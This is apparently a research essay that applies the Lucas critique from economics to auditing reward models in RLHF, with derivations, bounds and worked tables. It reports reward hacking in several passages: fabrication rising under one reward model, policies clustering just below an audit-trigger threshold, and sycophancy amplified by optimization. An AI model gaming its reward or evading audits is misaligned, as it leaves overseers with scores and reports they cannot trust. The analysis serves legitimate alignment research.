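Economists needed a way to find out from data whether an estimated relation survives changes in government policy. In 1983, Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined a property they called super exogeneity. If an equation explains one variable, y (output, for example), by another, z (such as inflation), then z is super exogenous when economists can estimate the equation's parameters without modeling how z is determined, and when those parameters stay the same if the process behind z changes. As in Hurwicz's definition, the second condition applies only to a stated class of changes. Hendry and Santos point out in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity* (2010) that no relation could be invariant to every possible change.

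The usual test relies on a piece of algebra. Let m be the average value of z under current conditions. Suppose y changes by b for each unit that this average moves, and by c for each unit that z moves around its average. Then

y = a + (b − c) · m + c · z + error

If b and c are equal, m drops out. A change in the average of z then affects y only through z, and the fitted equation still holds after the change. If b and c differ, m has a separate effect on y, and the intercept of a regression of y on z alone shifts whenever m does. In Lucas's Phillips curve, an extreme case, expected inflation has no effect on output, so b is 0, while c is θβ, or 0.5. Raising average inflation from 2 to 5 percent therefore lowers the intercept by 1.5.

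Engle and Hendry turned this into a test in 1993. Hendry and Santos restate the requirements as being that c is constant, that c equals b, that the equation's parameters don't respond to the changes in question, and that the error variance is constant. In outline, the economist models z on its own, identifies when its average or variance changed, and then adds measures of those changes to the equation for y. If the additions help to explain y, the equation is not invariant. Hendry and Santos automate the search for changes by giving each date its own indicator variable, adding the indicators in batches, and keeping those that matter.

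Both versions can detect a change in the equation only if something changed in z. They also detect some kinds of change far better than others, as Hendry and Santos show by simulation. The researchers generated 100 observations of two related variables and altered every coefficient for the last quarter of the sample. They moved the intercepts by at least 100 times the standard deviation of the random errors, but they chose the new values to keep the long-run averages the same. A standard test for a break found the change less than 15 percent of the time. When they moved only the intercepts, by five standard deviations, the averages shifted and the test almost always found the change, even when the shift lasted a single period.

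Lucas's example contains both kinds of change. A rise in average inflation shifts the line, which a test should detect. A rise in σ² flattens the slope on surprise inflation, but surprise inflation is zero on average, so average output doesn't change. A test for shifts in averages could easily miss the change in slope.

### The dispute over the evidence

By the 1990s most economists accepted Lucas's logic, but few had tested it. *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Ericsson and Irons, 1995) examined every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence supporting the critique. It also ran super exogeneity tests on UK money demand, presented the results as a refutation of the critique, and cited numerous other studies with similar results.

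These findings are only weak evidence against the critique if the tests often miss real changes. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) tried the super exogeneity test in a simulated economy where the critique was true by construction, and concluded that the test can't detect the critique's relevance in samples of realistic size.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, looked for a reason. Their simulated economy has households and firms that look ahead, and a central bank that changes its rule partway through. The bank first responds weakly to inflation, as the US Federal Reserve did in the 1970s, and then strongly, as the Fed did after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979. Nothing else changes. They drew 82 quarters of data from the first period and 61 from the second, fitted equations in which output and inflation depend on their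 own past values, and tested whether the coefficients had changed. They repeated this 20,000 times.

They had set the test to raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time. It detected the real change in only 3 percent of runs for the output equation and 9 percent for the inflation equation, so it was hardly better than chance. Lubik and Surico traced the failure to the errors in the fitted equations. The new rule had cut the standard deviation of these errors by more than half, while the standard test assumes that it stays the same. A corrected test found the change in 17 percent of runs for output and 45 percent for inflation. With 150 quarters in each period, the detection rate for inflation rose to 78 percent, but the test still missed the change in the output equation in most runs.

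The correction also changed the result on US data from 1960 to 2005. The standard test found no break in the equations for output and inflation, while the corrected test found breaks in both. Lubik and Surico's best estimates of the break dates were 1983 for output and 1981 for inflation, shortly after a break in the Federal Reserve's policy rule in 1980.

The simulations seriously weaken the case against the critique. If a test misses most real changes, a long list of studies that found no change is weak evidence that none occurred. The US breaks are harder to interpret, because their timing fits a response to the new rule but doesn't prove it. Some economists attribute the calmer economy of those years to smaller random shocks. In Lubik and Surico's model, smaller shocks can reproduce the calm but not the fall in inflation persistence, whereas the new rule reproduces both. They acknowledge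 that this result depends on their model.

Lucas's followers responded to his critique by building models from "deep" parameters, which describe people's preferences and the technology available to them and were supposed to be invariant. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested this by comparing such models with a simpler one on US data from 1966 to 1997. Output and inflation depend on people's expectations of the future in the deep models, but on past values in the simpler one, as in the equations that Lucas criticized. Estrella and Fuhrer checked whether each model fitted much better when its parameters could differ before and after known changes at the Federal Reserve.

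The simpler model passed. If its parameters were constant, differences as large as those observed would arise by chance between 19 and 66 percent of the time, depending on where the data were split. For the basic deep model, the chance was below one in ten million. A version with more flexible error terms did better but still failed at the 5 percent level for every split.

This is less of a reversal than it seems. The basic deep model failed only because its intercepts had shifted, and it otherwise fitted so poorly that the test couldn't have shown much about its other parameters. The simpler model also failed, though by a smaller margin, when Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the date of the break instead of fixing it in advance. When they included the Federal Reserve's rule in the test, every model failed. Lubik and Surico found that the test has low power, which makes the simpler model's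 passes weaker evidence of stability. The deep models' failures still count against them, because the test detected a change in them even though it seldom detects one.

Estrella and Fuhrer offer two explanations for why a backward-looking model might be stable after all. Past changes in government policy may have been too small to matter, or people may form their expectations from past values and keep doing so. In the first case, a larger change could still break the model, and Estrella and Fuhrer warn that stability under the changes in the data doesn't guarantee stability under future changes.

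### Whether invariant parameters exist

*The Limits of Inference with Theory* (Rust, 2014) raises the possibility that there are no deep parameters to find, which is more worrying than a model having the wrong ones. Rust's main example is the stigma of claiming welfare. A 1983 study found that only 69 percent of eligible American families took part in the main cash program for families with children. Economists explain such figures by including stigma in their models of people's preferences. They estimate its strength from the data, then treat it as fixed when they predict the effect of a reform. But a government can change the stigma. Rust argues that the Reagan and Clinton administrations did so by portraying claimants as impostors or as dependent on the state. When the Reagan administration audited people who received disability benefits, new applications fell dramatically, and Rust's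 models could explain the full drop only if stigma had increased.

He calls the problem a "ticking time bomb" under structural economics and expects that a future critic like Lucas may set it off. Lubik and Surico close with a similar doubt about modern models of the economy. These models explain how households and firms behave but often just assume a rule for the central bank, which could leave these models open to the same criticism.

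Rust's example is strong evidence against the claim that preferences are invariant without qualification, but weaker evidence against a claim in Hurwicz's form. A stigma parameter might well stay the same when the government raises benefits by 5 percent, and change when it runs a campaign against claimants. Economists would have to say which kinds of policy change they think leave the parameter the same, and have some evidence for it.

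Rust also thinks that economists should keep building such models, and he gives cases in which they predicted well. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a model of schooling decisions to Mexican families who had not been offered a subsidy for sending their children to school. It predicted reasonably well how families who were offered the subsidy would behave. Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair modeled the effort of salespeople at a contact lens company, and their model implied that the best sellers worked less hard once they reached a ceiling on commissions. The company removed the ceiling and lowered its sales quota, and revenue rose by 9 percent, about $12 million a year. These successes are good evidence because in both cases people faced terms that were absent from the data used to build the model. But Rust could find few such cases nearly forty years after Lucas's paper.

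### Modest interventions

Leeper and Zha accept Lucas's argument and ask when it matters in practice. They split the effect of a central bank's action into two parts. The direct effect is what would happen if people kept believing that the bank was following its usual rule. The expectations-formation effect is the additional change when people begin to suspect that the bank has adopted a new rule. Lucas's critique concerns the second effect, so if that effect is small, the old estimates still give a good approximation.

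To find out when it is small, Leeper and Zha built a model in which the central bank follows one of two rules, with the money supply growing by about 3 percent a year under the first and about 13 percent under the second. People can't see which rule the bank is following, so they infer it from how fast money has been growing. They start out 98 percent sure that it is the slower rule. The bank then departs from its normal behavior in various ways, and Leeper and Zha measure the effects on output after four years. The table gives the size of each departure in standard deviations of the bank's usual monthly surprises, and the effects in units of the usual variation in the direct effect.

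| Departure from the usual rule | Direct effect on output | Expectations-formation effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 every month for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 1/3 every month for 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 8 every month for 4 months, then none | 0.22 | −0.17 |

The first and last departures add up to the same total but have different consequences. A departure of two thirds of a standard deviation is unremarkable in any one month, but after 48 such months in a row, people give the slower rule a probability of only 4 percent, and their changed behavior cancels the whole direct effect on output. The huge four-month burst convinces people almost at once that the rule has changed, but they return to their old belief when it ends, and little trace remains after four years. The old estimates would still badly mislead someone interested in the first few months in that case.

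Leeper and Zha propose the size of the direct effect, in these units, as a warning sign, and call an intervention modest if the figure is well below 2. They reason that people have no reason to revise their beliefs while events stay within the normal range. The measure can raise false alarms. In a version of the model with rules closer together, at about 6 and 9 percent growth, the first departure in the table still has a direct effect of 3.32, but the expectations-formation effect is only −0.06. The measure can also miss a large expectations-formation effect if people were unsure of the rule to begin with. Leeper and Zha applied the measure to a model fitted to US data and found that many of the changes the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, yet affect output and inflation enough to matter to its decisions.

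Economists still use this reasoning. Harrison (2014) applies it to central banks' announcements about future interest rates, and would trust the estimated effect of an announcement only if the announcement is unlikely to change beliefs about how the bank behaves. Kitagawa and Martinalli likewise regard predictions that rely on a series of surprises as sensible for modest changes over short periods. They calculated the interest rates that would have best stabilized the US economy in 2006 and 2007, but reaching those rates would have taken large surprises for several quarters in a row, which people would probably have stopped finding surprising. For larger changes, they point to newer methods that use the measured effects of past announcements as well as past surprises. In a large class of linear models, these methods' predictions avoid Lucas's objection, provided that economists can identify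 the effects of enough different kinds of announcement.

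## What can change when the reward model is frozen

Lucas's problem arises because people behave differently under a new government policy. A frozen reward model doesn't adapt, so a given edit to a given text changes the text's score by the same amount before and after training. Even so, a sensitivity measured before training may still go out of date.

This is true of single texts, but auditors report averages. The argument that an average can change has four premises:

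1. For a frozen reward model, a given edit to a given text has a fixed effect on the score.
2. A reported sensitivity averages such effects over the responses in the audit.
3. The effects differ between responses, and the differences go along with some other property, such as length.
4. Optimization changes how common that property is.

If all four hold, the average changes too, unless shifts in opposite directions happen to cancel.

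The first premise needs only a small qualification, because reward models that sample a written judgment may score the same text differently each time. The second follows from how auditors define an average effect. The fourth is usually true, since training is meant to change the responses, though it may not change the relevant property. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third, which is an empirical claim about a particular reward model and attribute.

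In at least one reward model, the effect of one kind of formatting appears to depend on whether another is present. The deletion tests by Wang and colleagues imply that headers and bold text add 0.174 standard deviations to the proxy reward when list markers are present and 0.457 when they are absent. Wang and colleagues describe the two kinds of formatting as substitutes, meaning that each adds less when the other is present. The gold reward showed the opposite pattern, with headers and bold text adding 0.313 with list markers and 0.172 without them. The exact size of the interaction is uncertain because the program that deleted both kinds of formatting also joined each list into one paragraph, which could have affected the score by itself.

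The proof that Reber and colleagues give for RATE, the double-rewriting method, also allows for such differences, because in it an attribute's effect can depend on qualities that the rewriter does not change, such as topic.

### An effect that changes sign

Suppose a is 1 if a response opens with a summary and 0 if it doesn't, and b is 1 if it closes with one. The reward model scores responses by the rule

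r = a + b − 1.5ab

Either summary alone earns 1 point, but a response with both is repetitive and earns only 0.5. An opening summary therefore adds 1 point to a response without a closing summary and subtracts 0.5 from a response with one. Its average effect is

1 − 1.5 · (share of responses with a closing summary)

The average effect is 0.7 if 20 percent of responses have a closing summary and −0.35 if 90 percent do. The scoring rule is the same in both cases, but auditors who measured the effect in the first case would get its sign wrong in the second.

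Training against this very rule can cause the shift. Suppose 2 percent of the reference policy's responses open with a summary and 20 percent close with one, independently of each other. With β = 0.2, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives these shares:

| Kind of response | Score | Reference policy | Optimized policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 0 | 78.4% | 2.4% |
| Opening summary only | 1 | 1.6% | 7.4% |
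| Closing summary only | 1 | 19.6% | 90.1% |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The two kinds of response with a single summary get the same score, so optimization multiplies their shares by the same factor. Closing summaries remain more common because they were far more common at the start.

The measures of sensitivity no longer agree with one another either. For opening summaries, they give:

| Measure | Reference policy | Optimized policy |
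|---|---|---|
| Average effect over all responses (ATE) | 0.70 | −0.35 |
| Average effect where the attribute is present (ATT) | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Average effect where it is absent (ATU) | 0.70 | −0.46 |
| Difference in mean score | 0.70 | 0.02 |

After training, responses that open with a summary almost never close with one, so removing the opening summary lowers their score by almost a full point. Most other responses already have a closing summary, and adding an opening one would lower their score. Auditors who test removing opening summaries could therefore report that the reward model now favors them more strongly, while auditors who test adding them could report that it now penalizes them. Both teams would have measured correctly, even though the reward model has not changed.

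### When the average stays fixed

Write τ for an attribute's effect on a particular response, and w for the response's probability under the optimized distribution divided by its probability under the audit distribution. Then

optimized average of τ − audit average of τ = covariance of w and τ over the audit distribution

This holds exactly as long as the audit distribution gives some probability to every response that can occur after optimization. The average changes only if the responses that become more common have unusually large or small effects.

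The average effect cannot change if the effect is the same for every response, or if it varies only with properties whose shares stay the same. For example, if the effect of headers depends only on length, training can make responses more polite without changing the average effect, as long as it doesn't also change their lengths. RATE's tests under changed correlations met the second condition by design, because they kept the share of each attribute constant.

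The ATE requires a stable mix among all responses, while the ATT requires one among the responses that have the attribute. Training can change the mix among those responses even if the overall mix stays the same. How much of the attribute a response already has can also matter. Wang and colleagues point out that one more formatting element is worth less in a response that already has a dozen.

If an attribute has the same effect on every response, its average treatment effect stays the same when the distribution of responses changes, but measures based on correlation can still change. Under the simpler rule r = a + b, an opening summary always adds 1 point. If closing summaries are equally common with and without an opening one, the difference in mean score is also 1. If training leaves closing summaries in 90 percent of responses with an opening summary and 40 percent of the others, the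 difference becomes 1.5. A regression that includes both attributes would still estimate the effect as 1, but one that leaves out closing summaries would estimate it as 1.5. Lamparth and colleagues therefore expect linear reliance, their regression measure, to differ between the audit and optimized distributions.

### How far the average can move

When neither condition holds exactly, auditors might still hope to limit the change. A standard inequality gives

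change in average ≤ (largest effect − smallest effect) · TV

Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of responses. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Pinsker's inequality connects it to the KL divergence:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

Developers usually track the KL divergence already, so they could use it to derive a guarantee about every sensitivity with a known range of effects. However, the guarantee is weak. The table applies the guarantee to best-of-n selection. The last column gives the exact distance, (1 − 1/n) · n^(−1/(n−1)), when no two responses tie.

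| n | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Bound on TV from KL | Exact TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 256 | 4.55 | above 1 | 0.97 |

At n = 16, the bound allows the average to move by up to 96 percent of the range of effects. In the header example, where effects run from 0.2 to 1.2, that is a change of 0.96. But an average that starts at 0.8 and has to stay within that range can't fall by more than 0.6 or rise by more than 0.4, so the bound excludes nothing. From n = 20 onward, the bound on TV exceeds 1. To guarantee a change of less than 0.1 when effects differ by up to 1, the KL divergence would have to stay below 0.02 nats, about a tenth of its value for best-of-2.

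The bound is much more useful when auditors know which property the effect depends on, because they then only need to know how far the distribution of that property has moved. If the effect of headers depends only on whether an answer is long, and the share of long answers rises from 60 to 95 percent, that distance is 0.35. The bound then allows a change of at most 0.35, which is exactly the rise from 0.8 to 1.15 in the header example.

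The bound also requires a finite range of effects. Suppose an edit has an effect of 1,000 on one response in a million and no effect on the rest. The average effect is then 0.001. A policy that gives that one response once in a thousand responses raises the average to 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006 nats from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a related result about the reward itself. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the model they started from.

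### Familiar and unfamiliar responses

In the mildest case, optimization only changes how common each kind of response is among those the audit already covered. The effect measured for each kind remains correct, and auditors can reweight these effects to compute the new average. If an audit found that headers add 1.2 to the reward for long answers and 0.2 for short ones, those figures would still be correct after training, but the overall average of 0.8 would not.

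Reweighting can still give an imprecise estimate. Suppose an audit covers 2,000 responses, effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the kind of response that dominates after training made up 1 percent of the sample. The average effect across the whole sample has a standard error of about 0.01. The average for that one kind of response, which matters more after training, is based on only 20 responses and has a standard error of about 0.11.

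Auditors can't reweight responses they never saw. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in practice an unseen response is one that was too rare to appear in the sample. If a kind of response occurs once in 10,000 responses, a sample of 5,000 has a 61 percent chance of missing it. If the reward model scores that kind one standard deviation above everything else, the best policy at β = 0.1 produces it 69 percent of the time.

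Gaps in the audit are a separate problem from the distribution shift that Liu and colleagues describe, which involves gaps in the reward model's training data. If only the audit missed a kind of response, auditors can generate examples, score them and learn their effects. If annotators never compared such responses, auditors can still measure the effects but have less reason to think they reflect anyone's preferences.

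*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* calls this extremal Goodhart: worlds in which the proxy takes an extreme value may differ from the ordinary worlds in which its relationship to the goal was observed. The paper distinguishes two forms. One is an insufficient model. For example, a reward that rises steadily from one header to five might level off at ten, which a straight line fitted to the ordinary range would miss. The other is a change of regime. For example, a response might consist entirely of headers, so that the reward model treats it as a different kind of text.

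Experiments with simulated economies suggest that coverage matters more here than the amount of data. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, trained neural networks to predict an economy's next state. Networks that were accurate under ordinary conditions had errors up to about 40 times as large after shocks of five standard deviations. Xu then trained the same kinds of network on equally large samples that also covered rare conditions and other government policies, which roughly halved the errors after large shocks. An economic model generated these additional conditions. Auditors could get the coverage they need more directly, by selecting or training against the reward model and collecting the responses.

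### Reward models that change during training

Some developers refit the reward model while the policy is training. The reward model is then frozen only between refits, so the first premise fails. The same header in the same text might add 0.8 at one stage and 0.3 at the next. Auditors can learn little about one version from an audit of the previous one unless they can show that refitting preserved the effects.

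Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* why a reward model may need refitting even with unlimited data. Developers typically fit the reward model to comparisons between responses from the initial policy. If no setting of the network reproduces human preferences exactly, the best setting depends on which responses it has to fit. Suppose readers prefer longer answers up to 400 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can represent only a straight-line relationship between length and reward. The line slopes upward if developers fit it to answers of up to 400 words, and downward if they fit it to answers of 400 to 800 words. The slope therefore depends on the lengths of the answers in the data as well as on readers' preferences.

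Their remedy reuses the old comparisons. For a comparison between responses a and b, they compute the weight

(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) · (π(b | x) / π₀(b | x))

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the one that wrote the responses. If both responses have become twice as likely, the comparison counts four times as much. How annotators choose between two given texts doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so the labels remain usable. With enough comparisons and a limit on the weights, the reward model fits the current policy's responses as well as its form allows.

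In principle, developers would have to refit the reward model after every update of the policy. Ackermann and colleagues instead refit it after every 100,000 training samples, for two or three stages in total. At each refit, they also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy, reasoning that the new reward model should be accurate near it.

Tests of the method used summaries and short chatbot answers, with a larger reward model supplying the gold reward. With three stages, the win rate against reference summaries was 9 to 28 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the language model. For example, a model with 1 billion parameters won 73.6 percent of the time instead of 62.9 percent. The gains on chatbot answers were only about 3 points.

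These results support the staged procedure more than the correction to the reward model. In a comparison with one random seed, ordinary training reached 59.6 percent and the full method 71.7 percent. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave about two thirds of that gain, reaching 67.5 percent. Ackermann and colleagues also flattened the weights by raising the ratios to the power of 0.001 to limit their variation. A comparison that had become a million times as likely then counted only 1.4 percent more than one whose probability hadn't changed, so the refitted reward models must have relied on nearly the same mix of data as the original. A small two-dimensional experiment is better evidence for the correction. It used the weights without flattening, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds. With a fixed reward model, the policy improved at first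 and then got worse.

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the latest policy's responses, which costs more but avoids extreme weights. Gao and colleagues predicted from their scaling formulas that repeated rounds of this would reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise it, even among familiar responses.

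### The comparison with Lucas

Several authors have linked the Lucas critique to problems in machine learning. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, list it among the ideas closely related to Goodhart's law. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) treats predictions that influence their own outcomes as central to the critique. Xu describes a distribution shift caused by a new government policy as the critique's machine-learning form. None of these works applies the critique to a reward model's sensitivities, so that comparison needs its own justification. The comparison has two versions, which differ in what they treat as the part that adapts.

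One version treats the sensitivity as a reduced-form estimate. The 0.7 for opening summaries combines a scoring rule with the share of responses that have a closing summary, much as the slope of Lucas's Phillips curve combined sellers' willingness to shift production with the volatility of prices. As long as the reward model stays frozen, the rule 1 − 1.5b is structural, meaning that it holds under any change in the policy, the KL penalty or the selection method, while the 0.7 holds only if the share of closing summaries stays the same.

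Xu similarly proves that if a government's rule affects the economy only through the actions it prescribes, a model that has learned the effects of those actions can predict the results of a new rule. The predictions will be biased if the model has learned only the combined result of the old rule and its effects.

By the same reasoning, auditors could test a sensitivity by changing the mix of responses and recomputing it. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) run a similar test in *XChoice*, which estimates how personal characteristics influence the way people and language models divide a day between activities such as work, leisure and sleep. Citing Lucas, they shift the distribution of these characteristics and check how much their estimates change.

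But this version leaves out the main step in Lucas's argument, which is that sellers respond differently to the same price once inflation becomes more erratic. A frozen reward model always gives the same text the same score. Only the mix of texts changes, as it would if an economist measured the average effect of a tax cut in a young population and applied it to an old one. Auditors also have an advantage over economists because they can score any text they like, including texts that no policy has written. They can therefore inspect the structural relationship even if it is too complicated to summarize in one number.

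The other version treats the policy as the agent that adapts and the reward model as the rule it adapts to. Wang and colleagues draw a related analogy in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, with the policy as a firm and the reward model as its regulator. They trained copies of one starting policy against two equally accurate reward models, then asked the policies about some 300 things that don't exist, including invented studies, laws and towns. The starting policy made up details 83 percent of the time. The rate rose to 97 percent after training against the reward model that favored confident specifics, and fell to 17 percent after training against the one that favored displays of diligence. The policy's habits under one reward model would have been a poor guide to its habits under the other.

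This is closer to Lucas's argument, and it also explains why the mix of responses changes. A policy's tendency to put headers in long answers, or to close with a summary, comes from past training. Training on a new reward changes such tendencies, which also changes any average or correlation that depends on them.

A policy in training resembles the firms in Lucas's example, except that it need not look ahead. Those firms respond far more strongly to a temporary tax credit than to a permanent one at the same rate because they expect the temporary one to end. The training algorithm makes responses more likely if they have just scored better than others to the same prompt, and that update is the same whether developers will keep the reward model for ten more steps or a thousand. A language model that knew it was in training could perhaps take the future into account, but the mix of responses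 would shift even if it didn't.

In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, an audit checked any response that the main reward model scored much higher than a second reward model did, and penalized it if the gold reward didn't support the high score. Slightly more responses than expected had a score gap just below the one that triggered an audit. Wang and colleagues read this as a first sign that policies learn to evade a rule they can anticipate, but trial and error could produce the same pattern without anticipation.

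The lack of expectations also removes one reason economists had for trusting old estimates. Leeper and Zha trusted them for modest interventions because people would probably not notice the change. A small difference in reward can affect the policy without anyone noticing it, and the effect can build up with every update. *Performative Prediction* (2023) contrasts economics, where a single central forecast can move the whole economy, with machine learning, where many individual predictions each have an effect and together change the aggregate. A reward model likewise affects the policy through its scores on individual responses.

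How much this matters is an empirical question, as it still is in economics. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) cites a 2005 study by Rudebusch that found the Lucas critique only modestly important for models of monetary policy, and contrasts this with Lindé's criticism of the usual test. Reward model researchers have an easier task in one respect. If a policy responds only to the scores it receives, they can try to predict its next changes from its current responses and their scores, without modeling its beliefs.

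## Predicting how training changes responses

Predicting how training will change an attribute of responses requires knowing each sampled response's reward and how much of the attribute it contains. If responses with more of the attribute tend to get higher rewards than other responses to the same prompt, training increases the attribute at first, even if the attribute itself doesn't affect the reward. The initial change is proportional to the within-prompt covariance, which measures how the attribute and the reward vary together among responses to the same prompt. This result can be derived from either the best policy under a KL penalty or a single training step.

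### The covariance formula

Write f for the amount of an attribute in a response, such as its number of headers. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x), which equals the reference policy's average of exp(r/β). The average of f under the best policy is therefore the reference policy's average of f · exp(r/β) / Z(x). Subtracting the original average of f leaves a covariance:

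change in average f = Cov(f, exp(r/β)) / Z(x)

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that this is exact for any bounded attribute. When β is large compared with the differences in reward, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies to

change in average f ≈ Cov(f, r) / β

The other derivation doesn't assume that training reaches an optimum. In an idealized step, a training algorithm multiplies each response's probability by exp(η · A), where η is the step size and A is the response's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. The same approximation gives

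change in average f ≈ η · Cov(f, r)

where the covariance is now the one under the current policy. Both results have the form

change in average f ≈ κ · (average over prompts of the within-prompt covariance of f and r)

The coefficient κ is 1/β at the optimum, but early in training it is roughly η times the number of steps. The KL penalty's weight, β, should therefore affect how far the policy eventually moves, but not how fast it moves at first.

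The covariance has to be computed within prompts because training changes the policy's answers but not its prompts. Suppose a reward model scores every answer to a trivia question two points above every answer to a coding question. Trivia answers are shorter, but on every prompt, longer answers score higher. Length and reward may then be negatively correlated across the whole sample, but training would make the answers longer. For this reason, *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026), which predicts trained policies from existing ones, subtracts each prompt's average reward.

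Shapira and colleagues also derive an exact formula for best-of-n selection. The change in average f is n · Cov(f, Uⁿ⁻¹), where U is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than the given one.

Evolutionary biologists use the same covariance in the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. In *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, the equation gives the change in a population's average trait as the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, plus a term for biases in transmission from parents to offspring. *Price's equation made clear* describes transmission as a label for everything except changes in frequency. The formula for training omits the transmission term because it assumes an update only makes existing responses more or less common. Updating a neural network on one response also changes how it writes others, so the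 formula is an approximation even for a single step.

### Growth without a causal effect

For an attribute that a response either has or lacks, the covariance within a prompt is

p(1 − p) · (average score with the attribute − average score without it)

where p is the share of responses that have it. In the earlier data set of ten responses to one prompt, half have headers, and these outscore the others by 1.4 on average. The covariance is 0.25 · 1.4 = 0.35. At β = 2, the approximation predicts that the share with headers will rise from 50 to 67.5 percent, and the exact optimum is 67.6 percent.

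The difference in means, computed within each prompt, is the right measure for predicting the first change in behavior, even though it exaggerated the effect of headers on the score because longer responses had more headers. If the reward model ignored headers and gave every long response 1 point and every short one 0, the average treatment effect of headers would be zero. But four of the five responses with headers are long, compared with two of the five without, so the responses with headers would still score 0.4 higher on average. Training at β = 2 would then raise the share of responses with headers from 50 to about 55 percent.

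The share of responses with headers stops growing at about 67 percent. As β falls toward zero, the best policy gives only long responses, and two thirds of those have headers. Once every response is long, headers are no longer correlated with a higher score, so their share stops rising. Under the original scores, where headers do raise the reward, their share would approach 100 percent. A correlational measure can therefore predict the first change well and still be wrong about the final result of training.

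An attribute can also become rarer even though it raises the score. If a disclaimer adds 0.3 points but mostly appears in responses that would score 0.5 points lower than other responses without it, disclaimers become rarer at first.

Linear reliance, the regression measure, can give the same forecast if auditors combine it with the covariances among the attributes. In the data set, the centered coefficients are 0.84 for headers and 1.4 for length. Headers have a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of 0.10 with length, so

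0.25 · 0.84 + 0.10 · 1.4 = 0.35

The reward for length accounts for 0.14 of this total. Biologists similarly distinguish between the selection differential, which is the total covariance between a trait and fitness, and the selection gradient. *Quantitative Genetic Modeling of the Parental Care Hypothesis* explains that the gradient measures the association independently of other traits.

The approximation becomes unreliable as optimization gets stronger. At β = 0.2, it predicts that 225 percent of the ten responses will have headers. It can also get the direction of a change wrong, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose half of all responses agree with a user's mistake. Nine tenths of these score −0.5 and the rest score 2, while responses that correct the user always score 0. The agreeing responses score 0.25 lower on average, so under weak optimization,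 at β = 5, their share falls to 49 percent. Under stronger optimization, at β = 0.5, the few that score 2 get most of the weight and the share rises to 85 percent, although the approximation still predicts a fall.

Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the change on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selection chose agreeing responses more often on those prompts and less often on the rest. The difference in average score therefore predicted the direction well here, although the test used selection, not training.

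### Predicting the effect of an edit

Developers often want to know what will happen if they replace or correct a reward model. Write Δr for the new model's score minus the old one's. A policy that has trained for a while no longer moves in proportion to its covariance with the reward, because the KL penalty increasingly pulls it back. But if two runs start from the same policy with different reward models, the initial pull is the same in both. The difference between the runs should then be

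difference in average f ≈ κ · (average within-prompt covariance of f and Δr)

Wang and colleagues call this the covariance predictor in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They compare it with a price predictor, which uses the change in each attribute's deletion price:

difference in average f ≈ κ · (covariances among the attributes) · (changes in price per unit)

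The two agree if the edit to the reward model only adds a fixed amount per unit of each priced attribute. Suppose two attributes each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.4 within prompts, κ is 0.5, and an edit adds 1 point per unit of the first attribute. The forecast changes are

first attribute: 0.5 · 1 = 0.5

second attribute: 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2

The second attribute grows although its price hasn't changed. Now suppose that the edit also adds 0.3 points per unit of the second attribute. The forecasts become

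first attribute: 0.5 · (1 + 0.3 · 0.4) = 0.56

second attribute: 0.5 · (0.4 + 0.3 · 1) = 0.35

If the second attribute is length, which has no deletion price, the price predictor would leave out the extra 0.3 and still forecast 0.5 and 0.2. The covariance predictor would forecast correctly because Δr includes every difference between the two reward models, even unlisted ones.

The price predictor also assumes that each unit of an attribute adds the same amount to the reward. This is a poor assumption for formatting, since headers add less to the reward in this study when a response also has list markers.

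### Implanting price changes

To compare the predictors, Wang and colleagues needed edits whose content they knew. Their policy and reward model shared a base model, Qwen3-1.7B, and two stronger reward models supplied the gold reward. The parents were six policies that had already trained for 600 steps and differed only in their random seeds. A typical parent response had about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers. Of the parents' responses, 39 percent ended with a summary and 3 percent with a list of resources.

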